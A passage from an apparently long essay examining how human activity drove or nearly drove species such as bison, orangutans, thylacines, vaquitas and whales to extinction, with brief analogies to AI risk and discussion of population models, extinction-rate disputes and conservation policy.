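The threshold varies greatly between species. It is only 1 percent for moa, if Perry and colleagues are right that moa populations could grow by 0.5 percent a year. It is 20 percent for blue whales, Clark's example, using Struben's maximum growth rate of about 10 percent. For bison it is 40 percent.

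Later economists narrowed the result. Sinn (1982) reworked a related model so that catching costs rose as the population shrank, and found that even a species with very low growth should survive. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (1979) dropped the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch. Extinction then pays only if the starting population is small. For instance, if a large sale lowers the price, an owner has a reason to spread the killing over many years. Bison had no such protection because their price hardly moved.

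The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) describes a direct reply to Clark based on four populations, which were two Pacific tunas and Australia's northern tiger prawn and orange roughy. The researchers concluded that rebuilding fish stocks would also raise profits. But rising costs protect a species only if they make the last animals unprofitable to catch, and ownership can come too late to save it. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that cannot recover once their population falls below a minimum number. If the population is already small enough, a profit-maximising owner will drive it to extinction at any discount rate.

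### Whether one owner would have spared the bison

Bison bred fast enough that a single owner would have profited from keeping a herd. Suppose the owner made the same profit on every animal and could earn 10 percent a year on other investments. The owner would reduce the herd until an extra bison added only a tenth of a bison a year to its growth. On Taylor's figures, that happens at 3.75 million animals, which would supply about 560,000 hides a year indefinitely. The owner would still have killed most of the bison on the Plains, but millions would have remained. The number of independent hunters therefore made a great deal of difference.

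This calculation treats the land as free. The number of cattle in the United States rose from about 25 million in 1867 to more than 55 million in the late 1880s, and an owner might have preferred to raise cattle on the better grassland. Lueck argues that bison were too difficult and expensive to fence. They would have had a better chance on the poorer land, much of which was unsuitable for the longhorn cattle of the time.

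Ranchers eventually established private herds, and almost all present-day bison descend from five of them. Taylor thinks these herds probably saved the species. But the ranchers started with a few captured animals, after hunters had killed most of the rest. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* helps explain the delay. In their model, a society that could manage a resource well may still leave it open to everyone when its price is low. A hide worth two or three dollars would have paid for very little policing.

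### What people knew and who could have acted

Americans had plenty of warning. The *Times* report of 1872 predicted that hunters would wipe out the herds within a few years. The naturalist Joel Allen wrote in 1876 that the bison's extermination was more certain than that of any other large American animal, and a leather trade journal also predicted it in 1878. Newspapers and letters to Congress condemned the waste. Nobody had reliable figures, but unlike Ice Age hunters, these hunters and their buyers could not claim that they had no way of knowing the bison might die out. In 1886, the Smithsonian's chief taxidermist, William Hornaday, believed that the bison was nearly extinct and led expeditions to shoot some of the last ones for a museum display. He later became a leading campaigner for protecting the bison.

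People's advantage over the bison came from acting collectively. A hide hunter needed to know how to shoot and skin, but didn't need to understand the chemistry of tanning in England or the market for factory belts. Native peoples with the same mental abilities had hunted bison for thousands of years without wiping them out. The difference in the 1870s was a combination of firearms, transport and trade that no individual hunter had designed.

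The federal government alone could have coordinated all the hunters, but coordination protects a species only if whoever is in charge values its survival or its future yield. By 1982 enough whaling nations valued whales in this way to agree on a moratorium, whereas Delano found the loss of the bison useful. Alaska's fur seals fared better under the same government, which limited the catch on the Pribilof Islands to 100,000 a year. The company that held the lease paid the Treasury $55,000 a year and another $2 for every skin.

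## Forest clearing and the great apes

Most of the people who endanger orangutans want the land the animals live on, whereas hide hunters wanted the bison itself. Orangutans are the only great apes outside Africa and survive only on Borneo and Sumatra. Svenning and colleagues count several extinct kinds of orangutan among the large mammals that disappeared from mainland southern Asia in the late Quaternary. Orangutans, gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives, so the orangutans' situation is a direct example of the gorilla problem.

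The Bornean orangutan is critically endangered, the last Red List category before extinct in the wild. Borneo lost 39 percent of its rainforest between 1973 and 2010, according to *Changes to Sabah’s orangutan population in recent times*. The loss included 98,730 square kilometres of prime orangutan habitat, about the area of South Korea. Companies cleared forest for rubber, timber and paper pulp, but *Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* identifies oil palm as an especially large cause of clearing in recent decades.

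### Counting orangutans by their nests

Wild orangutans are hard to see, so surveyors count the nests that they build in trees to sleep in. Surveyors walk straight lines through the forest or fly over it in a helicopter, then convert the number of nests into a number of animals:

- Orangutans per km² = nests per km² / (*p* × *r* × *t*)

*p* is the share of animals that build nests (infants sleep with their mothers), *r* is the number of nests each builder makes per day, and *t* is the number of days a nest stays visible. Suppose surveyors find 250 nests per square kilometre, nine animals in ten build one nest a day, and a nest lasts 200 days. The density is then 250 / (0.9 × 1 × 200), or about 1.4 orangutans per square kilometre. If nests last 300 days instead, the true density is about 0.9. Nests rot at different speeds in different forests, so *t* is a serious source of error.

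Voigt and colleagues (2018), in *Global Demand for Natural Resources Eliminated More Than 100,000 Bornean Orangutans*, combined nest surveys from 1999 to 2015 with satellite maps of land use. They modelled how orangutan density varied with local conditions and used the model to estimate numbers across Borneo, including unsurveyed areas. They concluded that the population had fallen by more than 100,000 in 16 years.

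It is clearer that Borneo's orangutan population fell than by how much. *The Costs of Exclusion*, from the middle of the same period, estimates that the Malaysian state of Sabah had 11,000 orangutans, about a fifth of the Bornean population. That implies roughly 55,000 on the island, far fewer than Voigt and colleagues think disappeared. The two figures can't both be right, and the most likely explanation is that earlier researchers missed many animals.

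The best later counts come from Sabah. Surveyors flew over its main orangutan forests in 2002 and 2003 and again between 2014 and 2017. Orangutan numbers held steady in the large central forests but fell by as much as 30 percent in some patches surrounded by oil palm.

### Killing in forest that is still standing

Voigt and colleagues found that orangutans declined fastest where people cleared the land, but that most of the losses were in forest that was still standing, where far more orangutans lived. Suppose 10,000 orangutans live in forest that companies clear and 190,000 live elsewhere. If nine-tenths of the first group and half of the second disappear, clearing accounts for 9,000 losses and other causes for 95,000.

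Voigt and colleagues suspect that hunting was a major cause of the decline. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cites an estimate that people kill several thousand Bornean orangutans a year and eat about half of them. At 3,000 a year, that would be 48,000 deaths in 16 years, nearly half of the modelled loss. Orangutan populations recover very slowly because a female usually gives birth only once every seven or eight years.

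Selective logging, which removes only some of the trees, is less harmful in itself than clearing the forest. *Recent Surveys in the Forests of Ulu Segama Malua, Sabah, Malaysia* reports that more than 75 percent of Borneo's wild orangutans live in forests that people use for timber, and that great apes can survive there if the logging is light.

But the effects of forest clearing and killing are hard to separate. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* describes studies in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of the island, which found more orangutan killings near land newly cleared for plantations. Villagers also tended to hunt orangutans more where the surrounding forest had shrunk, and less where more of the population was Muslim, because of religious limits on eating apes. Some of the deaths that researchers attribute to hunting therefore result indirectly from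 clearing.

Hunting also began long before the palm-oil boom. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* uses records going back to the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who collected orangutans in Borneo in the 1850s, to argue that the animals used to be much more common. Hardly anyone lived in Borneo's swamp forests until commercial woodcutting began in the 19th century, so orangutans there had probably escaped hunters. Genetic studies suggest that Sabah's orangutan population shrank at least tenfold within the past one or two centuries. Ecologists call a forest that has kept its trees but lost its large animals an "empty forest", and Svenning and colleagues note that the animals often disappear before the habitat does.

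### Gorillas under protection

Most gorilla populations are also declining because of hunting, Ebola and forest loss. The mountain gorilla is an exception. It lives in two small areas: the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Bwindi, in Uganda. The Virunga population had fallen to about 250 by the early 1980s. By 2018, surveys had found just over 1,000 mountain gorillas in the two areas together.

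This recovery required active protection. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared gorilla groups that were accustomed to people with groups that were not. Guards followed the accustomed groups every day, and vets treated animals caught in snares. Between 1967 and 2008, these groups grew by about 4 percent a year, while the others in the same mountains shrank slightly. Tourists pay high prices to see the gorillas, which gives governments a reason to protect them. The gorillas' survival depends on people continuing to pay for guards and vets.

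### From lost habitat to lost species

Clearing a forest kills or displaces the animals in it, but whether a species dies out depends on how much habitat remains elsewhere. Ecologists estimate the number of extinctions from the species-area relation, *S* = *cA*^*z*. *S* is the number of species in an area of size *A*, *c* is a constant for the region and kind of organism, and *z* describes how quickly the number of species rises with area. When habitat shrinks, *c* cancels out:

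- Share of species remaining = (area remaining / original area)^*z*

A typical value of *z* is 0.25. If people destroy 90 percent of a habitat, the share of species remaining is 0.1^0.25, or 56 percent, so 44 percent eventually disappear. Losses rise slowly at first and then steeply, and they depend heavily on *z*:

| Habitat destroyed | Species lost if *z* = 0.15 | *z* = 0.25 | *z* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
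| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

Borneo had lost 39 percent of its rainforest by 2010. With the middle value, the formula predicts that about 12 percent of the species that live only in that forest will eventually die out, but it doesn't show which ones.

Those extinctions may take a long time. A few animals or trees can survive in a fragment of forest too small to support them permanently, and ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. Suppose clearing dooms 44 of a forest's 100 species, and half of the remaining doomed species disappear every 50 years. After 50 years, 22 would be extinct, so a count taken then would find only half of the eventual losses. After a century, 33 would be extinct. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, explain that the delay is longest for long-lived organisms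 and for plants whose seeds survive in the soil. They consider it impossible to estimate the delay for plants, which makes a prediction based on extinction debt difficult to disprove.

Other ecologists think the formula predicts too many extinctions, a case He and Hubbell (2011) make in *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*. Ecologists draw the species-area curve by searching larger and larger areas and adding each species when they find its first member. Clearing eliminates a species only when it destroys the last member, which usually takes more land. If ten trees of one species are spread along a valley, a surveyor working outward from one end may soon reach the nearest tree, but loggers starting from the same place must clear almost the whole valley to fell the tenth. He and Hubbell's objection applies to immediate extinctions. A species reduced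 to one or two trees may still die out later, so the formula could overestimate extinctions in the first decade but be roughly right over the next few centuries.

The formula also treats cleared land as uninhabitable, although some forest species can live in plantations or regrowth. And it is easy to apply to the wrong species. Settlers had cleared about half the forest in the eastern United States by the late 19th century, which, according to the formula, should have eliminated 16 percent of its species. Sixteen percent of the forest's roughly 160 kinds of bird is about 26, but only four went extinct. Pimm and Askins (1995), in *Forest losses predict bird extinctions in eastern North America*, pointed out that most of these birds also lived elsewhere. Only about 28 species depended on the eastern forest, and 16 percent of 28 is between four and five. This match is weaker evidence for the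 formula than it seems, because people also hunted one of the four, the passenger pigeon, on an enormous scale.

### Whether habitat loss is the main cause of extinction

Writers often describe habitat loss as the leading cause of extinction. For example, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collects historical disasters to help estimate future risks, including those from AI. He calls habitat destruction the largest driver of current extinctions, followed by invasive species and overhunting. His source for that ranking, a 2010 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, tracked how close living vertebrates were to extinction, so it is better evidence about species in danger than about species already extinct.

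Species that have already gone extinct show a different pattern. Saban and Wiens (2025) examined 912 plant and animal species that had died out in the past 500 years. Nearly two-thirds had lived only on islands, and Hawaii accounted for almost a quarter of the island losses, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown not salvation* (2025). Introduced species such as rats, pigs and goats caused the most extinctions on islands. Habitat loss caused the most on continents, but three-quarters of the continental extinctions were in rivers and lakes, so few resembled the clearing of a rainforest. Extinctions from habitat loss have become more common over time, while those from overhunting and introduced species have become less common.

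Peh and Bird seem to contradict this. They reviewed Red List records for 981 species that were extinct or survived only in captivity, and found that introduced species were the sole cause in just 9 percent of cases. In another 26 percent, introduced species were a confirmed, likely or possible cause alongside others, most often hunting or logging. Peh and Bird attribute the remaining 66 percent to unrelated factors, but note that researchers know the cause of only about a quarter of extinctions. Many species in the 66 percent may have no recorded cause, so the figure does not show that habitat loss killed them.

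Counting species can also give a single mistake a lot of weight. People released the predatory rosy wolfsnail on several Pacific islands to control another introduced snail. Peh and Bird report that it wiped out 51 native snail species in less than ten years. Those extinctions count as 51 cases in a table of causes, although they came from one policy.

The common claim fits present threats much better. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, describe habitat loss as the greatest current threat to endangered species on both islands and continents. The Wildlife Society's *Half of world’s bird species in decline* attributes bird declines mainly to deforestation, agriculture and logging.

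The IUCN's count of threatened species is a poor guide to whether the danger to species is growing. The count rose from 40,084 in 2021 to 50,633 in December 2026, according to the Serbian news report *Broj vrsta kojima preti izumiranje porastao za 10.000 za pet godina* (2026). But assessors had also examined many more species by then, and the threatened share was about 28 percent in both years. Discover Magazine reports that an update earlier in 2026 listed 49,505 threatened species out of 175,909 assessed. Compared with October 2025, assessors had added 3,289 species and the threatened total had risen by 859, an increase that new assessments alone could explain.

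Habitat loss is the leading threat to living species, but introduced species probably played a larger part in the extinctions since 1500. Many species that forest clearing has doomed could still be alive, and this delay, called extinction debt, may explain some of the difference. Conservation may save other threatened species.

### The dispute over the extinction rate

Biologists also disagree about whether extinctions are speeding up. Ceballos and Ehrlich argued in 2023 that the loss of whole genera of land vertebrates was "rapidly accelerating", was part of a sixth mass extinction, and could help bring down human civilisation. According to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*, each of the five earlier mass extinctions wiped out at least 75 percent of species.

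Wiens and Saban replied that Ceballos and Ehrlich had plotted the cumulative number of lost genera, which keeps rising even when extinctions slow down. They counted losses by decade and included plants, insects and other groups. They found 102 genera lost since 1500, or 0.45 percent of those IUCN had assessed. The worst decades were the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s. Conservation has probably helped since then, and many of the most vulnerable genera had already gone. IUCN is slow to declare recent extinctions, which makes the latest decades look better than they were, but such delays can hardly explain a century-long decline in losses.

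Wiens and Saban don't deny that many species are in danger. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) quotes Wiens as saying that past extinctions "do not reflect current and future threats". A slowdown in island extinctions is weak evidence about what will happen to continental forests.

Robert Cowie, Philippe Bouchet and Benoît Fontaine, who study molluscs and other invertebrates, object to how Wiens and Saban calculate the share of species lost. Scientists have described about two million species, but most have never been assessed for extinction. The 912 known extinctions are about 0.05 percent of all described species, but 0.6 percent of the 163,000 that IUCN had assessed. About 300 of the 6,000 assessed mollusc species, or 5 percent, are extinct. In *The Sixth Mass Extinction* (2022), Cowie, Bouchet and Fontaine extrapolated from land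 snails to estimate that 7.5 to 13 percent of all known species may have died out since 1500.

The highest of these estimates is more than 250 times the lowest, and both methods have faults. Dividing by all described species treats every unexamined species as alive. Extrapolating from assessed species assumes that assessors choose species regardless of whether they are extinct. Wiens and Saban found 32 insect genera in which the only assessed species was extinct although others in the genus were alive, so assessors seem to favour extinct insects. Land snails are also unusually vulnerable because many species are each found on only one island. The true share is probably well above 0.05 percent, but the evidence for 13 percent is weak.

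### Who clears the forest and who could stop it

Palm oil goes into cooking oil, processed food, soap and fuel. Farmers and plantation companies clear land to grow it for profit, governments want the jobs and tax revenue, and shoppers mostly want cheap goods. None of these aims requires killing orangutans. Villagers and plantation workers do kill some deliberately, for meat or to protect crops, but nothing suggests that they want to eliminate the species.

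Ignorance explains much less here than it did in the Ice Age. Satellites record the clearing, researchers have published estimates of the decline, and conservation groups have made the orangutan one of the world's most familiar endangered animals. A shopper may not know which products contain palm oil, and a farmer may see only the local animals, but governments and large companies cannot claim ignorance. The governments are not wholly indifferent, since Indonesia and Malaysia have both outlawed killing orangutans and set aside reserves for them.

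Private control of the land might have preserved millions of bison, but it offers orangutans little protection. A plantation company can keep rivals off its land, but it earns money from palms, and orangutans that eat young plants cost it money. If one company turned down a permit to clear forest, another could take it. A single shopper who gives up palm oil has almost no effect. A large boycott could backfire, because oil palms produce several times as much oil per hectare as soybeans or sunflowers, and replacing them would require more farmland elsewhere.

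Governments have much more power than any company or shopper, because they decide which land companies may clear. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* shows how much depended on those decisions when researchers mapped the Bornean orangutan's range:

| Status of the land | Share of the orangutan's range |
|---|---|
| Protected areas | 22% |
| Areas licensed for logging | 29% |
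| Areas licensed for oil palm | 19% |
| Areas licensed for timber plantations | 6% |
| Other unprotected land | 24% |

If people cleared the last three categories, orangutans would lose 49 percent of their range. The governments of Indonesia and Malaysia could keep most of that land forested by protecting it. They control nearly all of the Bornean orangutan's habitat, so the outcome does not depend only on thousands of actors whom nobody can coordinate. But they face pressure to approve plantations, both from voters who need work and from competition for export income. They would also need to prevent hunting in remote forests, which is harder than policing a plantation boundary.

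Competition among companies made forest clearing harder to stop, but the low value decision-makers placed on orangutans mattered at least as much. Even a single ruler of Borneo would probably have cleared much of the same lowland forest if revenue were the only goal. A ruler who gave orangutans even modest weight could have put more plantations on already cleared land.

People's advantage over orangutans comes from chainsaws, roads, finance and legal control of land, all of which depend on human intelligence and cooperation among many people. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they cannot own land, bargain over it or object to a permit to clear it.

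## Species people tried to destroy and species they tried to save

Most of the people who hunted moa or cleared orangutan forest were trying neither to destroy the species nor to save it. Some governments, however, paid hunters to get rid of a species or banned whatever was killing it. Comparing what those governments wanted with what happened gives some idea of how much intentions matter.

### The thylacine

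The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial predator that looked much like a wolf. It had been extinct on the Australian mainland for nearly 2,000 years when Europeans settled Tasmania in the early 1800s. The National Museum of Australia's *extinction of thylacine* puts the Tasmanian population then at about 5,000.

Sheep farmers hated the thylacine. The Van Diemen's Land Company, which held large pastures in the north-west, offered bounties on thylacines in 1830 and 1839, according to the University of Tasmania's *The Real Thylacine?*. Farmers in the south later lobbied for a government bounty, and from 1888 the Tasmanian government paid £1 for each adult and 10 shillings for each juvenile. Robert Paddle, who wrote a history of the species, argues that farmers blamed it for sheep they had lost to wild dogs, drought and bad management.

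By the time the scheme ended in 1909, the government had paid about 2,200 bounties. Times Higher Education reports that it paid an average of one every two days at the peak and only one in the final year. The museum estimates that people killed at least 3,500 thylacines between 1830 and the 1920s. A bounty on the young as well as the adults comes close to an intent to exterminate, although the farmers were trying to protect their sheep.

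Researchers disagree about whether the killing was enough to wipe out the thylacine. In 2003 economists led by Erwin Bulte published a model in which the bounty alone could not have caused the extinction. According to Bradshaw's blog post *No need for disease* (2013), this result and some anecdotes about sick animals made an unknown epidemic the default explanation. The evidence for an epidemic is weak. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* mentions outbreaks resembling distemper in captive thylacines and other marsupials, but describes such evidence as anecdotal and museum skins or bones as unlikely to preserve the virus. *Limited Genetic Diversity Preceded Extinction of the Tasmanian Tiger* found that thylacines also had little genetic diversity, which can leave a species more vulnerable to disease.

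Prowse, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) tested the epidemic theory in *No need for disease*. When they modelled the thylacine alone, the model produced an extinction only if they assumed heavy hunting, a small starting population or slow breeding, even when they added a disease from 1906 to 1909. They then added the thylacine's prey, the plants the prey ate, and introduced sheep that competed for those plants. These linked models readily produced an extinction without any disease.

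Rough arithmetic shows how losing prey could have made the same level of hunting fatal. Suppose Tasmania could support 5,000 thylacines and a small population could grow by 10 percent a year. The population could then replace at most 0.1 × 5,000 / 4, or 125 animals, a year, slightly more than the average of about 104 bounties a year. If sheep displaced half the prey, the island could support only 2,500 thylacines, which could replace at most about 62 animals a year, and the same hunting would eventually wipe them out. Nobody knows the real growth rate, so Prowse and colleagues' result means that hunting and lost prey could have been enough to cause the extinction, but disease may also have played a part.

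According to the University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon*, bounties on the thylacine continued even though scientists and other Tasmanians knew it was becoming scarce and might die out. Tasmania created a national park in 1916 partly to protect wild thylacines, but a 1923 survey found none there. A 1928 wildlife law still listed the species as "wholly unprotected". The government gave it full protection on 10 July 1936, and the last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo 59 days later, possibly from exposure and neglect.

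A few wild ones probably outlived it. Carlson (2018) combined physical evidence with confirmed and unconfirmed sightings and estimated that the species most likely died out around 1940, and no later than 1956. University of Tasmania researchers led by Barry Brook used 1,237 reported observations and concluded that it could have survived longer in the remote south-west.

The bounty bill passed parliament by a single vote, according to Discover Tasmania, so one politician might have stopped the public scheme. The scheme therefore clearly does not count as a structural risk under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. The test is less conclusive for the extinction as a whole, because farmers could have kept paying private bounties and their sheep would still have displaced the thylacine's prey.

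### Deliberate eradication

People have rarely managed to wipe out a widespread species on purpose. The two clearest successes were against viruses, which are only loosely comparable with animals.

The World Health Organization first resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959 but made slow progress until it began a much better organised campaign in 1967. Health workers searched for infected people and vaccinated everyone who might have caught the disease from them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only humans, caused an obvious rash, and could be prevented by a cheap vaccine that gave lasting protection. Even so, the campaign needed cooperation from nearly every country, including those on both sides of the Cold War. The United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus in laboratories.

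Between 1962 and 1976, vaccination teams cleared rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle and buffalo, from most of Africa. Governments then relaxed their efforts too early, and the virus spread again from the few places where it had survived. A global programme that began in 1994 eradicated it, and veterinary authorities declared the world free of rinderpest in 2011.

Coyotes survived a campaign at least as determined as the one against the thylacine. The US government has paid hunters and trappers to kill them since 1915, and for decades it also poisoned them on a huge scale. It helped to remove wolves from almost all of the United States outside Alaska, but coyotes spread from the western plains and deserts to every state except Hawaii. They breed young, have large litters and eat almost anything. When hunters kill some, the survivors have more food and raise more pups. The loss of wolves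 also removed a competitor. Guy Connolly and William Longhurst estimated in 1975 that a coyote population could withstand losing 70 percent of its animals every year, and that it would take about 50 years to disappear if it lost 75 percent every year.

Australian Geographic's *Iconic Australian animals that once had a bounty on them* reports that hunters killed up to 27 million kangaroos, wallaroos, bandicoots and other animals under Queensland's Marsupial Destruction Act of 1877. That is more than 7,000 times the museum's minimum count for thylacines, yet large kangaroos are still common. A species' breeding rate, range and diet affected its survival more than how much people wanted to destroy it.

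### The vaquita

The vaquita is a small porpoise that lives only in the northern Gulf of California, in Mexico. It drowns in gillnets, long walls of nylon mesh that fishers set for shrimp and for totoaba, an endangered fish. Martinez and Morland (2026), in *World's Rarest Porpoise Battles Extinction As Mexico Shrinks Protected Area*, report that a totoaba's swim bladder can sell for up to $10,000 in Asia, where people use it in Chinese medicine. The fishers have no use for the vaquita. *A global meta-analysis of gillnet bycatch of toothed whales* attributes the vaquita's decline to these accidental deaths, not inbreeding.

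Vaquitas are hard to see but click almost constantly to find their way, so researchers count the clicks. *Decline towards extinction of Mexico's vaquita porpoise (Phocoena sinus)* (Jaramillo-Legorreta, Cardenas-Hinojosa and colleagues, 2019) reports counts from underwater detectors at 46 sites. The average detector recorded 4.37 clicks a day in 2011 and 0.052 in 2018, a fall of 99 percent. The researchers combined this trend with a 2015 ship survey to estimate how many animals remained.

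By 2019 there were too few vaquitas for the usual statistical methods. Researchers now ask experienced observers to agree on the probability that they saw five different animals, or six, or seven, and so on. The later figures in this table are therefore minimum numbers for one part of the vaquita's range:

| Year | Vaquitas | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 600 | Estimate of the whole population |
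| 2015 | about 100 (47 to 191) | Estimate of the whole population |
| 2018 | about 9 (6 to 19) | Estimate of the whole population |
| 2019 | 7 to 15 | Animals seen |
| 2021 | 5 to 13 | Animals seen |
| 2023 | 8 to 12 | Animals seen |
| 2024 | 6 to 8 | Animals seen |
| 2025 | 7 to 10 | Animals seen |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from Rojas Bracho (2022), and those for the last three years from Cárdenas-Hinojosa, Rojas-Bracho and colleagues (2025), in *Vaquita Research Campaign 2025*. Observers gave the 2025 range a 67 percent probability. The weather that year was poor, and the vaquitas may have avoided the two large survey ships. The numbers are too uncertain to show a trend, but they rule out anything like the earlier decline of about 45 percent a year within the survey area. At least one or two calves were alive. In October 2026, Carrasco (2026), in *Conanp reporta avistamiento de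 tres vaquitas marinas; no pudieron fotografiarlas*, reported three more brief sightings, made during a training exercise, not a count.

### Why the fishing bans failed

Mexico tried to save the vaquita. It agreed on a refuge in 2005 and began enforcing it in 2008. In 2015 it banned gillnets throughout the vaquita's range for two years and paid fishers $74 million in compensation. Jaramillo-Legorreta and colleagues found no evidence that the ban slowed the decline. Between March 2016 and March 2019, people found ten vaquitas that had died in gillnets.

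The ban did little to change how people fished. The International Committee for the Recovery of the Vaquita (CIRVA), which advises the Mexican government, describes widespread illegal netting in broad daylight. Inspectors at San Felipe, the main fishing port, checked boats full of gillnets and then let them launch. In official records, fishers reported landing more than 1,000 tonnes of shrimp in 2023, far more than CIRVA (2026) thinks the few legal nets seen in use could have caught.

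Fishers also had no good alternative. CIRVA first called for safer fishing gear in 1999 and was still calling for it in 2025. Officials tested new gear in places with few fish, so catches were poor, and other fishers' gillnets interfered with the trials. The compensation scheme paid people to stay ashore, although CIRVA had wanted it to reward those who switched gear.

Dropping concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets is the only measure that has clearly worked. In 2021, researchers saw more than 100 fishing boats in the zero-tolerance area, a small zone where all fishing is illegal. The next year, the Mexican navy dropped 193 of these blocks there. Wyland Foundation (2023) reports that gillnetting in the area then fell by more than 90 percent. Fishers are likely to lose a net they set over the blocks, even if they are never fined for breaking the law.

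The zero-tolerance area and an extension with more blocks cover only 12 percent of the waters where vaquitas lived in 2015, and a fifth of the sightings in 2025 were outside them. Vaquita populations can grow by at most about 6 percent a year, so ten animals would add an average of 0.6 a year. One extra death every 20 months would cancel that growth. Even with no deaths in nets, ten vaquitas would need about 40 years to reach 100.

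In October 2026, Mexico cut the area of its permanent gillnet ban by 86 percent, to 1,562 square kilometres. President Claudia Sheinbaum said the change would protect wildlife and help fishers earn a better living. The marine biologist Lorenzo Rojas-Bracho, who chairs CIRVA, hoped that a smaller zone would concentrate enforcement where vaquitas live. CIRVA had broadly supported a reduction, but only to 4,884 square kilometres, about three times the area the government kept. The Center for Biological Diversity wrote in *Mexico Eviscerates Vaquita Protections* (2026) that Mexico never fully implemented the earlier rules.

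The Center for Biological Diversity and two other groups sued. The Center's own account, *Mexican Court Grants Limited Protection to Vaquita, Recognizes Rules Rollback* (2026), reports that an appeals court extended the no-fishing zone slightly but did not restore the larger ban. A lower court planned a hearing on 9 December about protection while the case continues.

Everyone involved has known for decades that gillnets were killing the vaquita. Hundreds of fishers set the nets, and when one stops, the others still catch shrimp and totoaba. But the whole species lives in Mexican waters, so the Mexican government could have prevented most of the deaths on its own. Fishers kept using gillnets because they were competing with one another, and weak enforcement allowed that competition to continue.

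### The baiji

The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River, is probably extinct. Fishers caught baiji by accident in nets and on lines of unbaited hooks, and some killed them while fishing with electric current. Ship traffic, dams and pollution added to the danger. As with the vaquita, the law protected the animal but did not stop most of the fishing that killed it. China also set aside a lake beside the river as a reserve but never established a breeding group there. In 2006 an international team searched the baiji's range for six weeks and found none.

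### Whaling and the 1982 moratorium

Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the 20th century. In the 1930–31 season alone, they killed almost 30,000 blue whales around Antarctica.

In 1946 the main whaling countries agreed to set up the International Whaling Commission, which managed catches to preserve the industry. Its Antarctic quota was 16,000 "blue whale units" a year. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil they yielded. Because the quota was a single total for all species, it did not protect the rarest. A crew that met one of the last blue whales had a strong incentive to shoot it, because it counted the same as two fin whales and took one chase instead of two. At first the Commission did not divide the quota between countries, so each fleet raced to catch as much as possible before the season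 closed.

Enforcement was weak too. Inspectors on factory ships came from the ship's own country, which let the Soviet Union kill about 180,000 whales that it never reported, many of them from protected species. The cheating mostly stopped after 1972, when the Commission began placing foreign observers on board. By then only a few hundred Antarctic blue whales remained, from an original population of more than 200,000.

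In July 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, for a moratorium on commercial whaling starting in the 1985–86 season. Most of the countries that voted in favor did not hunt whales commercially, and several had joined the Commission only recently. All seven that voted against were still whaling, so outsiders largely imposed the moratorium on the countries it restricted. The United States backed it by threatening to shut Japanese boats out of its fishing grounds, and Japan withdrew its formal objection. Norway kept its objection and still hunts minke whales. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

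Many humpback populations have recovered strongly. The one that breeds off Brazil grew from about 450 animals in the 1950s to about 25,000. Gray whales in the eastern Pacific also returned to more than 20,000, but their numbers have fallen sharply since 2016, probably because of changes in their Arctic feeding grounds. Antarctic blue whales are increasing but remain at a small fraction of their original number.

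The moratorium explains only part of the recovery. The Commission had already banned the hunting of blue whales and humpbacks in the 1960s, and gray whales were protected in the 1930s. North Atlantic right whales have been protected from hunters since 1935, but fewer than 400 are alive. Like vaquitas, they are being killed by accident, when ships hit them or fishing ropes entangle them.

### European bison and wolves

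Hunters killed the last wild European bison in the 1920s. About 50 survived in zoos and private parks, and all living European bison descend from 12 of them. Breeders in several countries kept a shared register of the animals and began returning some to the wild in the 1950s. Svenning and colleagues cite a more than 160-fold increase in Europe's bison since the early 1960s, from a very small starting population.

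Europe's wolves increased more than 18-fold over the same period. They needed much less help than bison, because they spread on their own once people killed fewer of them. Svenning and colleagues attribute the return of large animals in Europe to greater tolerance, and note that such recoveries are most common in rich regions. Fewer Europeans now depend on a small flock of sheep, so most lose nothing to wolves. But farmers who do lose livestock have campaigned for more culling, and in 2025 the European Union relaxed its protection of wolves.

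### What separated rescue from failure

A change in people's values helped every species that recovered, but it did not guarantee recovery. Mexicans and foreign donors have spent heavily on the vaquita, which the biologist Gerardo Ceballos calls a national icon. The baiji also had official protection. Concern for the thylacine came too late, and concern for the vaquita never gave anyone control over how crews fished in the Gulf of California.

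Cheap substitutes eventually helped whales. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps from the 1860s, but the worst slaughter came later, when faster ships could catch bigger whales and chemists had learned to turn the oil into margarine. In time, vegetable oils took over that market too, and scarcity made whales expensive to find. Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because it was no longer profitable. Both voted for the moratorium in 1982, probably out of sincere concern for whales, but by then they had no whaling industry left to lose.

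Agreement among users seems to have been the least common way species were saved. Whaling countries had an agreement for decades but set the quotas too high, and fishers in the Gulf of California never had a workable agreement.

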